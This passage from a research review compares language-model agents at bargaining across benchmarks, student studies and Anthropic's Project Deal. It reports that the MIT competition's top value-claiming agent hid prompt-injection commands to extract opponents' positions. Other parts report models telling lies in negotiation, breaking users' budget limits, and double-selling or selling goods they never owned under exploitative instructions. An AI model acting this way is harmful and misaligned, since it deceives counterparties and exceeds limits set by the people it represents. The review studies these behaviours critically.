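| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.19 |
| Fixed concessions of 30% | 99.9% | 0.39 |

All the frontier models did much better than GPT-4o-mini, which did worse than the simple program. Among the frontier models, general ability is a poor guide to bargaining performance. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor, while GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4. Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small model, matched Google's much more powerful Gemini-3.1-Pro. A tendency to accept bad deals doesn't explain these differences, since 12 of the 13 models never agreed to a price when no deal could suit both sides.

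The models' ranking barely changed when the researchers switched from invented prices to price histories of 831 Amazon products. Across the 11 models they tested both ways, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. This suggests the differences between models are stable, at least against this kind of opponent.

Even the best models won only about 77% of the surplus that a program designed to play optimally against the simulator would have won. To find the cause, the researchers gave models extra information. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden characteristics closed only 1% of the gap, while telling it the actual characteristics closed the gap entirely. So the model struggled to act on probabilities, though it could exploit a limit it knew. GPT-4o-mini gained little even when it knew the opponent's limit.

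In another test, 13 models bargained with opponents whose wording gave reliable clues to their bargaining style and with opponents whose wording did not. All 13 won a smaller share when they had the clues, which should have helped them, because warm messages led them to concede too much. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, similarly found that in deals with several terms, models that learned the other side's preferences took them into account early in their reasoning but didn't reliably reach better deals.

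Specialised programs can still do better than general models. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that agents built around Bayesian probability won more surplus than frontier language models in games with several players. The Bayesian agents made aggressive offers that others often rejected, while the language models made cautious offers that other language models usually accepted.

Bargaining harder risks losing the deal. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which had agents negotiate with suppliers, the models that took the most surplus per deal were also the ones that occasionally held out until talks collapsed.

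The simulated opponent in TERMS-Bench reacts to prices and patterns of concession, not to arguments, so a model gains nothing from being persuasive. This matters for the by-product view because, if persuasion improves with general ability, the benchmark may understate how much the strongest models have improved.

### When a small model beats a larger one

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) reports only a weak link between model size and strategic success. The researchers tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five classic games in which each player makes one choice. The correlation between size and payoff was 0.37, so size accounted for about 14% of the variation in payoff.

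In IBM's Granite family, the 3-billion-parameter model outscored the 30-billion-parameter one on average in all five games, but the lead was clear in only two. One was a Vickrey auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, because a lower bid may lose you the item without saving you money when you win, and a higher one may make you overpay. The small model always bid its true value and scored 74.3 out of 100, while the large one scored 69.4.

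The small Granite model's other clear lead over the large one was in Cournot duopoly, a game in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their combined output rises. The small model scored 26.0 and the large one 13.2. But Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the study, scored highest at 48.9, so the results from this game are little evidence that bigger models are worse at strategy.

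Differences in the models' habits may explain some of these results. In Chicken, two players each choose whether to dare or give way, and both do badly if both dare. The 8-billion-parameter Granite model dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3- and 30-billion-parameter versions never dared. Training can give models different attitudes to risk even if they understand the game equally well.

The study's design weakens its evidence against the by-product view. None of the five games is a negotiation, so a model can't ask questions, trade one term for another or improve on a rejected offer. The models were also far smaller than frontier models. The study does show that greater general ability doesn't always improve strategic choices, even when the rules are simple.

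### More reasoning before each move

Many recent models can reason privately before they reply, and users can often control how much the models reason. Varying the amount of reasoning is another way to test the by-product view, because more reasoning can improve a model's performance on other tasks without further training.

Zhang and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets didn't reliably improve bargaining. Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and found that with more effort, the agents agreed sooner and lost less to delay. But the joint surplus before counting delay didn't change significantly, and neither did how the agents divided it.

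Hakimov and colleagues found much larger gains when they turned reasoning on. Besides Deal or No Deal, they used two games that require cooperation. In Clean Up, two players must arrange their objects so that their grids match, but each sees only its own grid. In Air Balloon Survival, players agree on which items to keep aboard a sinking balloon within a weight limit. In the easier versions both players value the items alike, and in the harder ones they rank them in opposite orders. The table gives scores out of 100 for games in English, first without reasoning and then with it.

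| Model | Deal or No Deal | Clean Up | Air Balloon Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3 → 87.9 | 75.2 → 99.8 | 80.1 → 98.0 |
| Claude-4 | 90.1 → 94.4 | 81.9 → 85.5 | 26.2 → 83.8 |
| Qwen-3 | 22.5 → 57.9 | 35.8 → 87.9 | 0 → 88.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5 → 24.3 | 28.1 → 4.1 | 40.9 → 2.3 |

With reasoning, GPT-5's average score across the three games rose from 62.5 to 95.2. Hakimov and colleagues report an overall improvement of 31.4%, apparently meaning points on a 100-point scale, and say that reasoning raised the cost by nearly 400%. The Llama model got worse, but that comparison is less direct because its reasoning version was a separate model with additional training.

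The findings probably differ partly because the models started with different amounts of reasoning. Hakimov and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, whereas Liang and Xu compared different amounts in a model that already used reasoning. A little reasoning may prevent serious mistakes, and more may add little. The supply contract results fit this explanation, since the two models without reasoning accepted nearly all the losing contracts.

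The tasks also differ in how many options the agents have to compare. The 35 items on the balloon allow more than 34 billion possible selections, so it helps to spend time comparing them. A price negotiation has far fewer options. More reasoning may also help two agents find a good package without helping either one get a larger share of it.

The scores may overstate how much bargaining improved. Hakimov and colleagues multiplied the quality of the results by the percentage of games the models completed according to the rules. In Deal or No Deal, a single message in the wrong format could end the game, so some of the gains may come from following instructions more carefully. Both players were also copies of the same model, so the scores don't show whether reasoning helped one side get a better deal from an independent opponent.

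Direct comparisons between these studies also need caution because their results may depend on the choice of models and the technical set-up. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites a reproduction of an earlier negotiation benchmark that found this could happen. A better test would keep the game and opponent fixed, change only one agent's reasoning budget, starting from zero, and report the joint surplus and the agent's own share separately.

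### Newer models may have practised bargaining

A link between general ability and bargaining supports the by-product view only if the more capable models weren't also trained to bargain. If a developer improved a new model's reasoning and also rewarded it for profits in simulated sales, its Elo rating and its bargaining would both improve, just as they would if general ability had caused the whole improvement.

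Developers have the means to train models to bargain. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) presents a negotiation dataset based on human preferences and uses it to improve models through prompting and fine-tuning. *TERMS-Bench* describes negotiation as lacking the built-in checks that mathematics and code have, but its simulator has access to both sides' limits and scores each deal automatically. A developer could use that score as a training reward, and outsiders would probably not know.

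Liang and Xu acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiment why models from different companies bargain differently. The causes could include the training text, the rewards, safety training or the instructions given to human raters. To isolate one cause, researchers would have to vary the later training while keeping the underlying model the same.

Some results are weak evidence that models haven't practiced bargaining extensively. When Qwen3-Max sold to a copy of itself, it gave the buyer more than nine tenths of the surplus, which would be odd if Alibaba had successfully trained it to earn profits as a seller. But Alibaba might have trained it only as a buyer, or in negotiations so different that the skill didn't carry over.

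To avoid a losing contract, a model must calculate its profit and follow an instruction to reject losses. Of the 138 losing contracts that Liang and Xu classified, 79% involved retailers agreeing to pay more than their expected revenue. Better training in mathematics and following instructions could fix this without any practice at bargaining. It's harder to say why GPT-5.2 won a larger share than GPT-5-mini. As a supplier, GPT-5.2 held out for an average of 2.46 rounds, compared with 2.03 for GPT-5-mini. Better planning could explain this, but so could training that rewarded higher profits.

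Comparing models of different sizes from the same family reduces the problem, because they probably had similar training. Liang and Xu compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models this way and found that larger ones made fewer losing contracts. Tabacof and Joglekar's Gemma sellers also improved with size before any added bargaining training, though unevenly. These comparisons still aren't conclusive, because a developer could have given the whole family some undisclosed bargaining practice. The larger models might then have learned more from it, as the larger Gemma models did when Tabacof and Joglekar trained them at the original learning rate.

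## Untrained models against business school students: PieArena and the MIT competition

The by-product view predicts that the best models will bargain about as well as skilled people, even if nobody has rewarded the models for making deals. Ranking models against one another can't test this prediction. Zhu and colleagues tested it by having students at the end of a business school negotiation course bargain with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. The researchers did not train GPT-5 to bargain, though OpenAI may have done so without disclosing it.

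### How PieArena pairs its players

In a PieArena negotiation, each side receives private instructions that state what every term is worth to it and what it gets if the talks fail (its BATNA). The two sides then exchange messages in their own words for up to six rounds. To close a deal, both must submit identical terms. A program then calculates each side's surplus.

Zhu and colleagues collected more than 25,000 negotiations between models and 167 sessions with students. In mirror-play, both sides were copies of one model or both were students, which measures how much joint surplus that type of negotiator creates. In cross-play, two different models bargained, which shows which of them claims more. In the remaining sessions, a student bargained with GPT-5.

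The researchers ranked the models by their shares of the surplus in cross-play. Elo ratings, which change after every game, depend on the order in which the games take place, so the researchers fitted all the results at once. In their formula, model A's expected share is

1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* = *a* − *b* + *f* + *r*

Here *a* and *b* are the skill ratings of A and its opponent, *f* adjusts for who spoke first, and *r* adjusts for any advantage from A's role. If everything is equal, *z* is 0 and A should get half. The top model without a scaffold, GPT-5, had a rating of 0.22, and the bottom one, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5, had −0.36. That gap implies a split of about 64 to 36 in GPT-5's favour.

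The adjustments matter almost as much as skill. In a case about the price of a contractor's job, *r* was 0.47, so one role would take about 62% of the surplus between equally skilled models. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage, and a model that did so would take about 47% against an equally skilled opponent.

The 13 ranked models were a select group. Of the 149 models that always walked away from the impossible land deal, only 20 also reached a deal in all six attempts at a job-offer case, with matching terms that left both sides better off than no deal. Zhu and colleagues then removed some for practical reasons and added newer models. So even a model near the bottom of the ranking is more dependable than most of the chat models they started with.

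### Creating value in a job offer

In the mirror-play case, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms. The 23 pairs of students created 87.4% of the attainable joint surplus on average. The table shows how some of the models compared, with and without PieArena's scaffold of planning prompts. The averages cover only the negotiations that ended in a deal.

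| Players | Joint surplus, no scaffold | Joint surplus, with scaffold | Deals in 20 attempts, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student pairs | 0.874 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 19 → 19 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.953 | 0.948 | 20 → 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 19 → 18 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 19 → 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 | 18 → 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 19 → 20 |
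| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 20 → 12 |

Without the scaffold, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-4 did significantly better than the students. Six of the 13 models did significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5, which came out after GPT-5. The other four did not differ significantly from the students. So some untrained models could find good trades at least as well as people who had just taken a course in it, but being recent and capable did not guarantee that a model could do so.

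Mirror-play may also make the models look better at bargaining than they are. Two copies of GPT-5, unlike two students, share the same habits of expression and much the same idea of a sensible deal, which could make it easier for them to understand each other.

### GPT-5 against the students

In the first test against students, a student tried to sell a small property to GPT-5. They negotiated only over price, with $200,000 of surplus to divide. Of 89 sessions, 82 ended in a deal. Zhu and colleagues analysed 68 of these deals, selected so that GPT-5 spoke first in half of them and had the scaffold in half.

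GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus overall, with 58.1% when it had no scaffold and 62.4% when it had one. Its lead over the students was statistically significant in both cases (*p* = 0.019 and *p* < 0.0001). The difference between the two shares was not significant, so GPT-5 apparently didn't need the scaffold's tactical coaching to do better than the students on price.

However, the students always sold and GPT-5 always bought. Part of GPT-5's lead may come from being the buyer, since in the contractor case the role alone could produce a lead of about this size. Zhu and colleagues used the property case only for students against GPT-5, so their data can't separate the effects of skill and role.

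The students' incentives were also imperfect, because they could win $200 in a lottery for completed deals, which encouraged them to close a deal but not to hold out for a better price. They had other reasons to try, including individual feedback and a course assignment analysing their own performance. Zhu and colleagues cite a review of 74 experiments that found larger payments made no substantial difference to average behaviour in bargaining.

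The second test was a negotiation over a job offer with seven terms. The students had a lesson on deals of this kind just before the exercise, and GPT-5 had the scaffold in every session. Of 55 sessions, 51 ended in a deal, and Zhu and colleagues analysed 40 of these. Students played the recruiter in half of the 40 and the candidate in the other half, so neither side could benefit overall from having the better role. Students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.27).

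Despite this result, the students could have had a real advantage that 40 deals were too few to confirm. The 95% confidence interval for their average share runs from 44.5% to 62.9%. Zhu and colleagues claim only that they found no evidence of a medium or larger difference. The test also can't show how GPT-5 would have done without the scaffold.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, claimed "systematic evidence of AGI-level performance" and described frontier agents as intellectually and psychologically ready for high-stakes economic work. The later version concludes only that several frontier models are competitive with trained negotiators in the scenarios tested, with occasional lapses in arithmetic and in following instructions. The data support the later claim much better than the earlier one.

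Even the later claim depends on how good the students were. They came from a single school, and none of the tests involved professional negotiators. Zhu and colleagues point to a 2011 study by Herbst and Schwarz in which professionals did not significantly outperform trained students. But professionals also have industry knowledge and long-standing relationships, which are of little use in a case where the instruction sheet contains all the relevant facts.

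The scenarios may also have favoured GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues adapted them from well-known teaching cases, and GPT-5's training text may have included discussions of how to solve the originals. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how GPT-5 would bargain over something unfamiliar.

### What the scaffold shows about unused skill

PieArena's scaffold can help show whether a model lacks bargaining skill or has it but doesn't use it. Before each message, the model updates a private record of the offers and the other side's likely priorities, then plans its next offer using tactical advice.

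Claude Opus 4.5 created 80% of the attainable joint surplus without the scaffold and 90% with it, so it could find better trades than it usually did. The gain appeared only with the planning step, as the record alone made no significant difference. Claude could apparently use a good tactic when advised to, but seldom chose it unprompted.

Grok-4.1-Fast needed less help, gaining about as much from the record alone as from the full scaffold, even though the record includes no advice on tactics. Asking the model what the other side wanted seems to have been enough to produce the gain.

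The scaffold did little for GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-4. One reason is that a model that already creates 96% of the joint surplus can gain at most four percentage points. These models may also do similar planning in their private reasoning without being asked. The scaffold's small effect on them fits the by-product view's prediction that stronger models will need less coaching, although Claude Opus 4.5, also a strong model, still needed it.

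The averages overstate the scaffold's benefit because they leave out failed negotiations. With the scaffold, Gemini-2.5-Flash created more surplus per deal but closed only 12 deals instead of 20. If each failure counts as zero, the scaffold lowers its average from 0.75 to 0.52 and Grok-3's from 0.81 to 0.72, but still raises Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.76 to 0.90. Some of the failures may have been clerical, since a deal counted only if both sides submitted identical terms.

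The extra planning also seems to have caused mistakes. In cross-play over several terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated its own payoff correctly 80% of the time without the scaffold and 57% of the time with it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the additional text overloads weaker models when they add up a deal's value.

### Arithmetic and lying

Arithmetic and bargaining skill were surprisingly unrelated in PieArena, although the by-product argument treats arithmetic as one of the abilities that make up bargaining skill. OpenAI's o4-mini, set to high reasoning effort, calculated its payoff correctly 96% of the time but took only 36.5% of the surplus in deals over several terms, the lowest share of any model. Grok-3 was right only 15% of the time and took 50.1%. Across 3,270 such deals, Zhu and colleagues found that being better at arithmetic than the opponent had no detectable effect on a model's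 share.

This is a reason to doubt that separate abilities combine into bargaining skill on their own. Arithmetic may still be useful, though, because only exact answers counted as correct, and a negotiator may need only a rough idea of which terms are valuable.

Lying was more closely related to the results. Zhu and colleagues counted false claims of fact, such as a made-up limit set by a boss. Without the scaffold, Gemini-3-Pro told about 0.40 lies per message, GPT-5.2 0.34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.32, GPT-5 0.23 and Grok-4 0.11. In deals over several terms, telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with a surplus share about three percentage points higher.

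These counts are approximate. GPT-5 judged which statements were lies, and on a sample of 96 transcripts its counts correlated at 0.76 with those of two human annotators. A panel of eight AI judges often disagreed with one another. In any case, the link between lying and share is too small to explain most of the difference between good and bad negotiators.

### How much a prompt can change: the MIT competition

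PieArena compares many models under two sets of prompts, whereas Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, compared many prompts on one model, GPT-4o-mini. In their competition, organised by researchers at MIT, 253 entrants from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent faced every other agent, in about 120,000 negotiations over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair.

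GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, closed only about half the possible deals in TERMS-Bench, so the competition is now mostly outdated as a measure of what models can do. It still shows how much instructions alone can change the way a model bargains.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Agents with warm prompts closed more deals. In negotiations over several terms, this earned them more points overall, though they earned fewer points per deal. Agents with dominant prompts earned more points per deal but created less joint surplus.

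These are correlations, because the entrants chose what to write. Someone who wrote a warm prompt may also have given better advice on other matters. Warmth may also help current models less, because warm agents did better by avoiding failed talks, and a model that already closes 99% of possible deals has few failures left to avoid. The effect of dominance may not carry over either, since instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect in Anthropic's later Project Deal.

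The agent with the best combined results prepared before it negotiated. Its prompt instructed it to work out its goals, the value of each item, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities, then compare several strategies, and to keep this analysis secret. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint surplus, the 93rd for value claiming and the 97th for how satisfied its counterparts were.

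That is an impressive record for a single prompt, but Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test the prompt without the preparation, so the gain could have come from the preparation, the secrecy or some other part of the wording. PieArena compared models with and without a scaffold, so it is better evidence that planning helps, though planning helped some models far more than others.

The agent that claimed the most value did so by hiding commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, a technique called prompt injection. When an opponent then offered worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?", a line from a popular negotiation method. The agent ranked in the bottom 4% of the competition for counterpart satisfaction. A high share of the surplus can therefore reflect an opponent's poor security as well as the winner's bargaining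 skill, and a person would be unlikely to fall for the same commands.

### Similar surplus from different behaviour

Even when models match people's results, they may get them by different means. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then had groups of AI agents play the same games. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and the value of every other colour differed between players and was private. In each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, which the other two could accept or refuse. The people kept the money they earned from trading.

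The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. Qian and colleagues also programmed specialised Bayesian agents, which tracked the probability of each possible valuation. When a player accepted or refused a trade, these agents ruled out the valuations that didn't fit that choice, then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain.

The Bayesian agents earned more than both people and language models, and they reached 74% of the best possible joint surplus in the simplest version of the game. GPT-4o earned about as much as people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro earned significantly less. Prompting the models to draft several proposals and pick one made no significant difference for either.

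People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and in a survey afterwards they often mentioned fairness. The language models did not stick to equal numbers and sometimes offered as many as five chips for one. A player who values blue chips at $0.15 and red ones at $0.75 breaks even by giving five blue for one red, but many of the models' proposals would have lost them money.

Because other models usually accepted these cautious offers, GPT-4o could match people's total without driving hard bargains. Qian and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this style from cooperative conversations in training, or may lack feedback from the outcomes of deals. They didn't test either explanation. If the second is right, there is reason to expect bargaining training to help.

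Each group contained only one type of player, so GPT-4o never traded with a person or a Bayesian agent. Qian and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's readiness to concede could lead it to give away too much against a tougher opponent.

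## Claude agents trading employees' belongings: Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods and real money, whereas the students and models in PieArena bargained over invented jobs and properties. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Both Claude models in the market are general assistants with no known bargaining training.

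### How the market worked

Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a prompt for that person's agent. Each person had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what they earned from sales and minus what they spent.

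The agents traded on Slack, a workplace messaging platform. Software cycled through them at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language, with no fixed procedure. Once trading began, the employees could not advise their agents or veto a deal.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In Runs A and D, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In Runs B and C, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees actually exchanged goods only for the deals in Run A, but Anthropic didn't tell them this until they had completed a survey about all four runs.

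In Run A, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

Some of the agents behaved oddly. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Such a deal may create little or no surplus even at a good price. While two agents were arranging a day out with an employee's dog, one of them claimed to have been busy moving house.

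### One bicycle at two prices

One employee wanted to sell a broken folding bicycle, about ten years old. When Opus agents represented both sides, the buyer's agent advertised for any kind of bike and said it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for about $75. The buyer's agent pointed out that the bicycle needed work and offered $55, the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65. When Haiku represented the same seller, the same buyer got the bicycle for $38.

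Opus got a much better price than Haiku, but neither Opus agent bargained especially well. The buyer's agent revealed its budget before anyone had made an offer, and the seller's agent didn't try to exploit that.

A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $35 when Haiku did. Opus started at $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up. Haiku started at $40, and a buyer negotiated it down. The average difference between the models was far smaller.

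### Estimating the difference between the models

Some employees own more desirable things than others, so simply comparing Opus users with Haiku users could be misleading. Anthropic used person fixed effects, a statistical method that compares each person with themselves. Suppose someone's agent closed seven deals as Opus in Run B and five as Haiku in Run C. The model changed but the person's belongings and instructions didn't, so the difference of two deals is evidence about the model. Someone who had Opus in both runs can't be used for this comparison.

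Using this method, Anthropic estimated that Opus users completed 2.07 more deals than Haiku users. The agents competed for the same goods and the same buyers' money, so Opus may have won some deals that Haiku would otherwise have made. Giving everyone Opus therefore wouldn't necessarily add two deals per person.

For prices, Anthropic compared sales of the same item in different runs. The estimates fit this formula:

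price = *item* + *run* + 2.68*S* − 2.45*B*

Here *item* is the item's usual price level and *run* adjusts for differences between the markets. *S* is 1 if the seller's agent is Opus and 0 if it is Haiku, and *B* is the same for the buyer's agent. Anthropic fitted the formula to all 782 deals in the four runs, but the comparison depends on the 161 items that sold at least twice.

An item that sells for $20 when both agents are Haiku has an expected price of $22.68 when only the seller is Opus, $17.55 when only the buyer is Opus, and $20.23 when both are. So a better model helps its user mainly when the other side has a worse one. These estimates measure how the two sides split the value of a deal, and they don't show whether Opus created more surplus in each deal.

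The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so a difference of about $2.50 is substantial. The table shows the main estimates. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | *p* |
|---|---|---|
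| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller, same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer, same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| User's satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The evidence that Opus got better prices is good, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The *p*-values imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers.

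A stricter comparison used only the 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, once through Opus and once through Haiku. They sold for $3.64 more on average through Opus (*p* = 0.011). The total difference was about $160, so a single item like the ruby, with its $30 gap, could account for nearly a fifth of it.

Each person's model was randomly assigned, but their trading partners were not. Anthropic warns that its estimates of Opus's price advantage may be too high if Opus found better opportunities. For example, Opus might have sold to someone who badly wanted the item, while Haiku sold to the first person who asked. Finding an eager buyer is a useful trading skill, but a different one from haggling.

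When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated $2.45 effect of changing the buyer's model. Opus may have done especially well against Haiku, which the formula can't capture because it just adds the effects of the seller's and buyer's models. But these averages cover different items, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons of the same item.

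### Asking for a tougher negotiator

Some employees asked their agents to be friendly, and others asked them to bargain hard. One told his agent to start with very low offers when buying. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers' items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.43). The items that sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1 and was not significant (*p* = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, which was not significant either (*p* = 0.778).

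The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee asked for an "exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent stayed in character throughout the bicycle negotiation. Sounding like a cowboy, or like a tough negotiator, may be easier for an agent than holding out for a better price.

This evidence is weaker than the comparison between Opus and Haiku because nobody assigned the instructions at random. People who ask for a tough negotiator may differ from their colleagues in what they own and what they expect to pay. Anthropic also notes that its result partly conflicts with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did.

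Advice during a negotiation may help more than instructions given beforehand. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a simulated user. Across 11,200 negotiations with eight models, having a user to consult raised an agent's payoff by 13.7% on average. The gain disappeared when the user sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

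Haiku 4.5 gained the most of the eight, at 19.0%, which suggests that Haiku users in Project Deal might have done better if they could have stepped in. But the simulated user was GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model whose advice may have helped Haiku more than an ordinary person's would.

### Users of the weaker model did not notice

After trading ended, the employees saw their results from all four runs and rated them without knowing which run was real. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Satisfaction with individual deals didn't differ significantly either.

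Anthropic also asked people to rank the four runs, judging each by everything they had bought and sold in it. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. If the model had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 35% of the time.

A user of a weaker agent has little reason to suspect a loss. Someone who sells a bicycle for $38 may be happy to be rid of it, and would normally never learn that another agent could have got $65. In this experiment people could compare the runs, but they ended up with different items in each, so someone might reasonably have preferred a Haiku run that included a book they wanted over an Opus run with slightly better prices.

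The survey could have missed a modest preference for Opus. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus run for the result to be statistically significant. Averaging the fairness ratings could also have hidden some complaints. If one end of the scale meant "unfair to the buyer" and the other "unfair to the seller", ratings from people who paid too much and people who sold for too little would have cancelled out.

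Still, Haiku users lost money on average and showed no clear sign of knowing it. Customer satisfaction may therefore be a poor measure of how well an agent bargains. *Choose Your Agent (2026)*, which compares ways of using AI in negotiations, similarly suggests that people may enjoy making the final decision themselves, even when overruling an AI adviser costs them money.

In the same survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like theirs.

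### Larger losses in a simulated consumer market

Anthropic compares its results with those of Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) in *The Automated but Risky Game*, a separate study from PieArena. The study simulated sales of real consumer products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, between a buyer agent and a seller agent. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer wasn't allowed to exceed its budget, and the seller wasn't allowed to sell below cost.

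Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, as the strong negotiator to measure how much money a weak agent costs its user. They compared the prices that different pairs of models agreed on in 39 cases that every pair completed.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
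| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

In Project Deal, weak sellers and weak buyers lost about the same amount, whereas elsewhere weak sellers lost much more. The difference may be because second-hand goods have no retail price for a seller to defend.

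Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' losses as lost profit, but the percentages refer to the sale price, so the percentage loss of profit would be larger. Suppose a product costs the seller $80 and two strong agents agree on $94. If the price falls by 14% to about $81, the seller's profit drops from $14 to about $1. The averages also depend heavily on houses. The mean price between two strong agents was about $1.4 million, so the price of a phone had almost no effect on the result.

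Some agents also broke their users' limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget 11.8% of the time as a buyer and sold below cost 7.9% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 6.3% and 5.8%. DeepSeek-R1 went over budget 1.7% of the time. More capable models weren't always better at staying within budget. OpenAI's o3 went over 2.7% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, did so 0.4% of the time.

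Buyers overspent only when their budget was below the retail price. Zhu and colleagues set some budgets 20% below the seller's cost so that the right choice was to walk away.

Generous budgets caused a different problem. Some buyers revealed that they could pay more than the retail price, and the seller then persuaded them to do so. Buyers with plenty of money also tended to accept early, even when they stayed below the retail price.

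The weak models in this study are now several generations old, and the researchers deliberately did little to improve the prompts, so the percentages are a poor guide to what users of current agents would lose. But both studies show that users can lose money when the other side has a better agent, and most of the tests across many models show the same pattern.

### What a friendly office market leaves out

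Project Deal shows that general models can run a small market of real goods, and that a more capable model can get better prices without any known training in bargaining. This supports the by-product view, though it compares only two models. Opus 4.5 may also have been better than Haiku without being a good haggler, since it ranked near the bottom in PieArena's deals over price alone.

The conditions were unusually easy, because the traders were colleagues who had volunteered, were spending $100 from their employer, and would meet to exchange the goods. One told the interviewer that he wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and says that agents deployed in the real world should not work entirely without human approval.

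*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave in harder conditions by simulating a week of second-hand trading between strangers. Five models each controlled 20 of the 100 agents in the market. Even under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer.

When the researchers instructed agents to exploit other traders, the share of their sales that were completed with missing or misdescribed goods rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. The agents' average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33, mostly from selling things they had never owned. An agent that gets good prices from honest colleagues could still lose everything it pays to one of these sellers.

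Project Deal included no professional traders and no agents trained specifically to haggle, so the prices Opus got don't show how it would do against either. A dealer who buys bicycles every day knows what a broken one will sell for after repair, and an agent trained to haggle might take far more from Opus than Opus took from Haiku.

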